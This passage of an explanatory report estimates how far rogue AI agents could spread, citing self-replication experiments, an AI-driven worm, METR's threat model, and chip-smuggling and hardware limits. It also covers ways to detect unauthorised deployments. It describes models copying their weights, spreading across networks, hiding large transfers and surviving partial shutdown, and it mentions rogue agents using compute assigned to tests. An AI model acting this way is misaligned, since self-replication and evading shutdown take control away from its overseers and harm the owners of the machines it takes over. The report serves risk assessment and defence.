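The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an openly released Qwen model instead. Their results therefore don't measure how likely they would be to get their own weights out of a developer's systems. The table also leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%.

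Air and colleagues also showed that a copy could go on to make another. Starting from a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked only one further machine, so the number of copies rose one at a time, from one to four, and the experiment did not measure exponential growth. If every copy had kept making new ones at the same pace and none had stopped, there would have been more than 100 million within a day.

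Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, came closer to measuring growth. They ran the prototype worm from the University of Toronto and its partners 15 times, for seven days each, on a closed network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it identified the planted weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and installed working copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some runs reached seven generations of copies.

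These copies were agents, and few of them could have been deployments, because only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a processor that could run the model. Agents on the other machines sent their requests elsewhere. The researchers had too few processors to equip every simulated network, so in the main runs a shared pool answered all the requests. In a separate test, the worm set up the model itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

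The number of infected machines grew roughly in a straight line at first and then slowed. In a week, the worm spread from one machine to about 21, including the first. On an unlimited network, exponential growth at that rate would produce about 210,000 infected machines after four weeks, while a constant 20 new infections a week would produce about 80. The test can't show which is more realistic because its network had only 33 machines and the worm soon ran short of easy targets.

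The most recent test is Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. They estimated that such a population would have a doubling time of days and would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

The main experiment described in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

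Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to over 99%. Going from one device to eight takes only three doublings, so the doubling time of days is a projection. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's software had started the agents, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the researchers themselves described the results as an upper bound for this reason and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

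### Why a success rate is not a growth rate

A laboratory success rate is the chance that an agent can copy itself to a machine the researchers chose. The growth rate outside the laboratory also depends on how many machines the agent tries, how many of those are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run a copy, and how long each copy survives.

In a hypothetical example, each agent tries ten machines a day and succeeds on 40% of the suitable ones. The Toronto worm had a similar overall success rate of 39%, because it took control in 44% of attempts and copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled. Each copy in the example lasts ten days, the median time Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion.

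| Suitable share of machines tried | New copies per agent per day | *R* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as in a test network | 4 | 40 | Doubles in about 4 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 0.2 | 2 | Doubles in about a week |
| 1 in 40 | 0.1 | 1 | Stays level |
| 1 in 200 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Dies out |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. Guan and colleagues gave every machine in their network at least one weakness and installed no defensive software, so their test corresponds to the first row. Air and colleagues told their agents which machine to attack, so they didn't test whether agents could find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors. They think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle in practice.

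Large models are also hard to copy unnoticed. The Qwen3.5-122B files take up about 119 gigabytes, and cybersecurity experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that moving that much data around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Smaller models are easier to move without attracting attention, and Qwen3.6-27B did better in the same test at less than a quarter of the size.

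Laboratory results can also understate the danger, so they don't provide a safe upper limit on the growth rate either. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, Air and colleagues didn't adapt any model to the task, and stronger models have come out since. A criminal could also help the agents with difficult steps.

Growth models can still limit how long a fast-growing population could have stayed hidden. If defenders would certainly notice 10,000 copies, a population that started from one copy and doubled every three days could go unnoticed for about 40 days, and one that doubled every month could do so for more than a year. If no such population has been found, that is stronger evidence against rapid spread than against slow spread, and no evidence against a thief who keeps a fixed number of copies.

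### METR's threat model and the price of computing

METR introduced its rogue replication threat model in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues, it defines a distinct class of threat, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Both abilities affect how large a population of these agents could become.

Agents that rent computers need an income, which also limits how many can run. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100 processor, enough for the smaller Qwen models, at $1 to $2 an hour. Agents that together earned $100 million a year and spent it all on rent could keep about 5,700 to 11,400 of these processors running. A model that needed eight of the more expensive H100 processors would cost $20 to $32 an hour at their prices, so the same income would pay for only about 360 to 570 deployments. This limit does not apply to agents on hijacked machines, because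 the owners pay for the computing.

Evading shutdown matters because a partial shutdown may only delay growth. If authorities removed 99% of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 doubled every week, the population would return to 10,000 in less than seven weeks. Authorities would have to keep removing copies fast enough to hold *R* below one. Guan and colleagues also point out that surviving copies of their worm could attack cleaned machines again.

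METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines possible rogue deployments inside four AI companies. Agents there wouldn't need to earn money or break into outside machines, but they would have to hide from the people who own the processors and keep the logs.

AI companies have meanwhile reduced the role of replication in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic removed autonomous replication from the capability thresholds for one of its safety levels in 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer determines whether a model can be released. Estimates of growth may therefore depend increasingly on voluntary tests by companies or tests by outsiders.

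### A ceiling from hardware

A hardware ceiling requires no assumption about how agents spread. Eight of Nvidia's H200 processors have 1,128 gigabytes of memory between them, so a server with eight of these chips can just hold a one-terabyte model with a trillion weights. If somebody had diverted 100,000 such chips, they could run at most

100,000 / 8 = 12,500 deployments.

If each server ran 50 agents at once, the servers could run 625,000 agents in total. Fifty is plausible because the memory left after loading the weights would give each agent about 2.5 gigabytes for its running record. A server could run more agents if their records were short.

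The ceiling depends heavily on the model's size and the storage used per weight. Storing each weight in half a byte would let four chips hold the trillion-weight model and double the ceiling to 25,000 deployments. A model with five trillion weights at one byte each would need five servers, which would lower the ceiling to 2,500. If each chip ran its own copy of a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, the ceiling would be 100,000.

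### Estimating smuggled chips

Smugglers evade US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Smuggled chips are a natural starting point for estimating an upper limit because the chips' makers don't know where they are.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, based their argument in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) on China's long history of smuggling American technology and the strong incentives to obtain better chips. They also built a statistical model. CNAS's announcement, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips for 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

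One part of the model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, based on journalists' investigations, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives about 118,000 chips, close to the published median. Most of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller, where the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom.

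Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, updated these figures in April in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimated that smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimated number of actual chips was lower, at 466,000, because many were newer and faster than an H100.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. One starts from sellers, as CNAS did. The other starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists allege were diverted, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that about 25% of diversion becomes public, which would imply a total of 1.1 million. It then adjusted the diversion estimate to a median of 530,000, because some allegations may be wrong and some of the chips may never have reached China.

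Nobody has measured the 25% detection probability either. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed a range of 10% to 80%, so the same allegations could imply totals that differ by a factor of eight. The estimate based on sellers had a median of 700,000. The two estimates broadly agree, but some of the same cases may appear in both, and Epoch AI took the main assumptions of its seller model from CNAS. Averaging the two narrows the final interval, perhaps by more than is justified when they share evidence.

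| Epoch AI's estimate to the end of 2025 | Chips | Most deployments, at 8 chips each | Most agents, at 50 per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of 90% interval | 211,000 | 26,000 | 1.3 million |
| Median | 466,000 | 58,000 | 2.9 million |
| High end of 90% interval | 1,086,000 | 136,000 | 6.8 million |

The last row gives a more cautious ceiling, because the true number of chips is as likely to be above the median as below it. That row still omits chips smuggled in 2026. But many of the smuggled chips are H100s, which have only 80 gigabytes of memory each. A trillion-weight model would need at least 13 of them, so the true maximum for such a model is probably lower than the table shows.

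### Why the ceiling is loose

Nearly all of these chips probably do ordinary work, such as training Chinese companies' own models. The number of agents would reach the ceiling of 6.8 million only if every smuggled chip ran a stolen model, and there is no evidence that even one in a thousand does. If one in a thousand did, the median estimate would be about 58 deployments and 2,900 agents.

The ceiling can also be too low, because a thief doesn't need smuggled chips. A Chinese state agency could run a stolen model on chips bought legally or made by Chinese firms. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at about a third of China's computing power, so including the rest would roughly triple the ceiling. Thieves elsewhere could rent processors under a false name or hijack somebody else's.

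Small models need a different upper limit because they can run outside data centres. Nolan reports that Anthropic's researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. XLab estimates that the Kimwolf botnet contains 1.8 million boxes, which would allow 120,000 deployments at 15 boxes each. Saxton gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Even a large population of agents could therefore get little done if it were limited to such hardware.

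The number of processors does not limit the number of files, because storing a model requires no AI chips. A single 20-terabyte disk can hold 20 copies of the trillion-weight model. The ceiling also applies only to the live population, not to the footprint.

### Missing kilograms and copied files

Nuclear inspectors have a more direct way to detect theft, which is to check whether a plant's stock adds up. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, calculates

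material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, sends out 80 and ends with 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in a pipe or a measurement may be wrong, but somebody has to explain the gap. Measurement errors limit what this method can detect. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year with a 1% measurement error, 80 kilograms, or ten times that amount, could go missing undetected.

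An inventory doesn't reveal whether someone has copied model weights, because a developer that should have 22 copies of a file will still have 22 after a thief copies one. It is useful only for finding stolen disks or extra copies on the developer's own machines.

Stock accounting does work for chips, because taking a chip reduces the stock. Epoch AI gives the example of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference gives investigators about 50,000 chips to look for. At eight per server, those chips could run at most 6,250 deployments. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, since the chips could have been in storage or somewhere the count didn't cover.

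A developer can apply the same method to computing time inside its own data centres. Suppose it has 10,000 processors, which provide 240,000 processor-hours a day, and its records of authorised jobs and idle time account for all but 1,000 of those hours. An unauthorised deployment that runs all day on eight processors uses 192 processor-hours, so at most five could fit in the unexplained time. If the records overstated authorised and idle time by 1%, the limit would rise to about 17. The developer would also have to check what each authorised job was doing, because rogue agents on the German wiki and in the attack on Hugging Face used computing time that OpenAI had assigned to legitimate tests.
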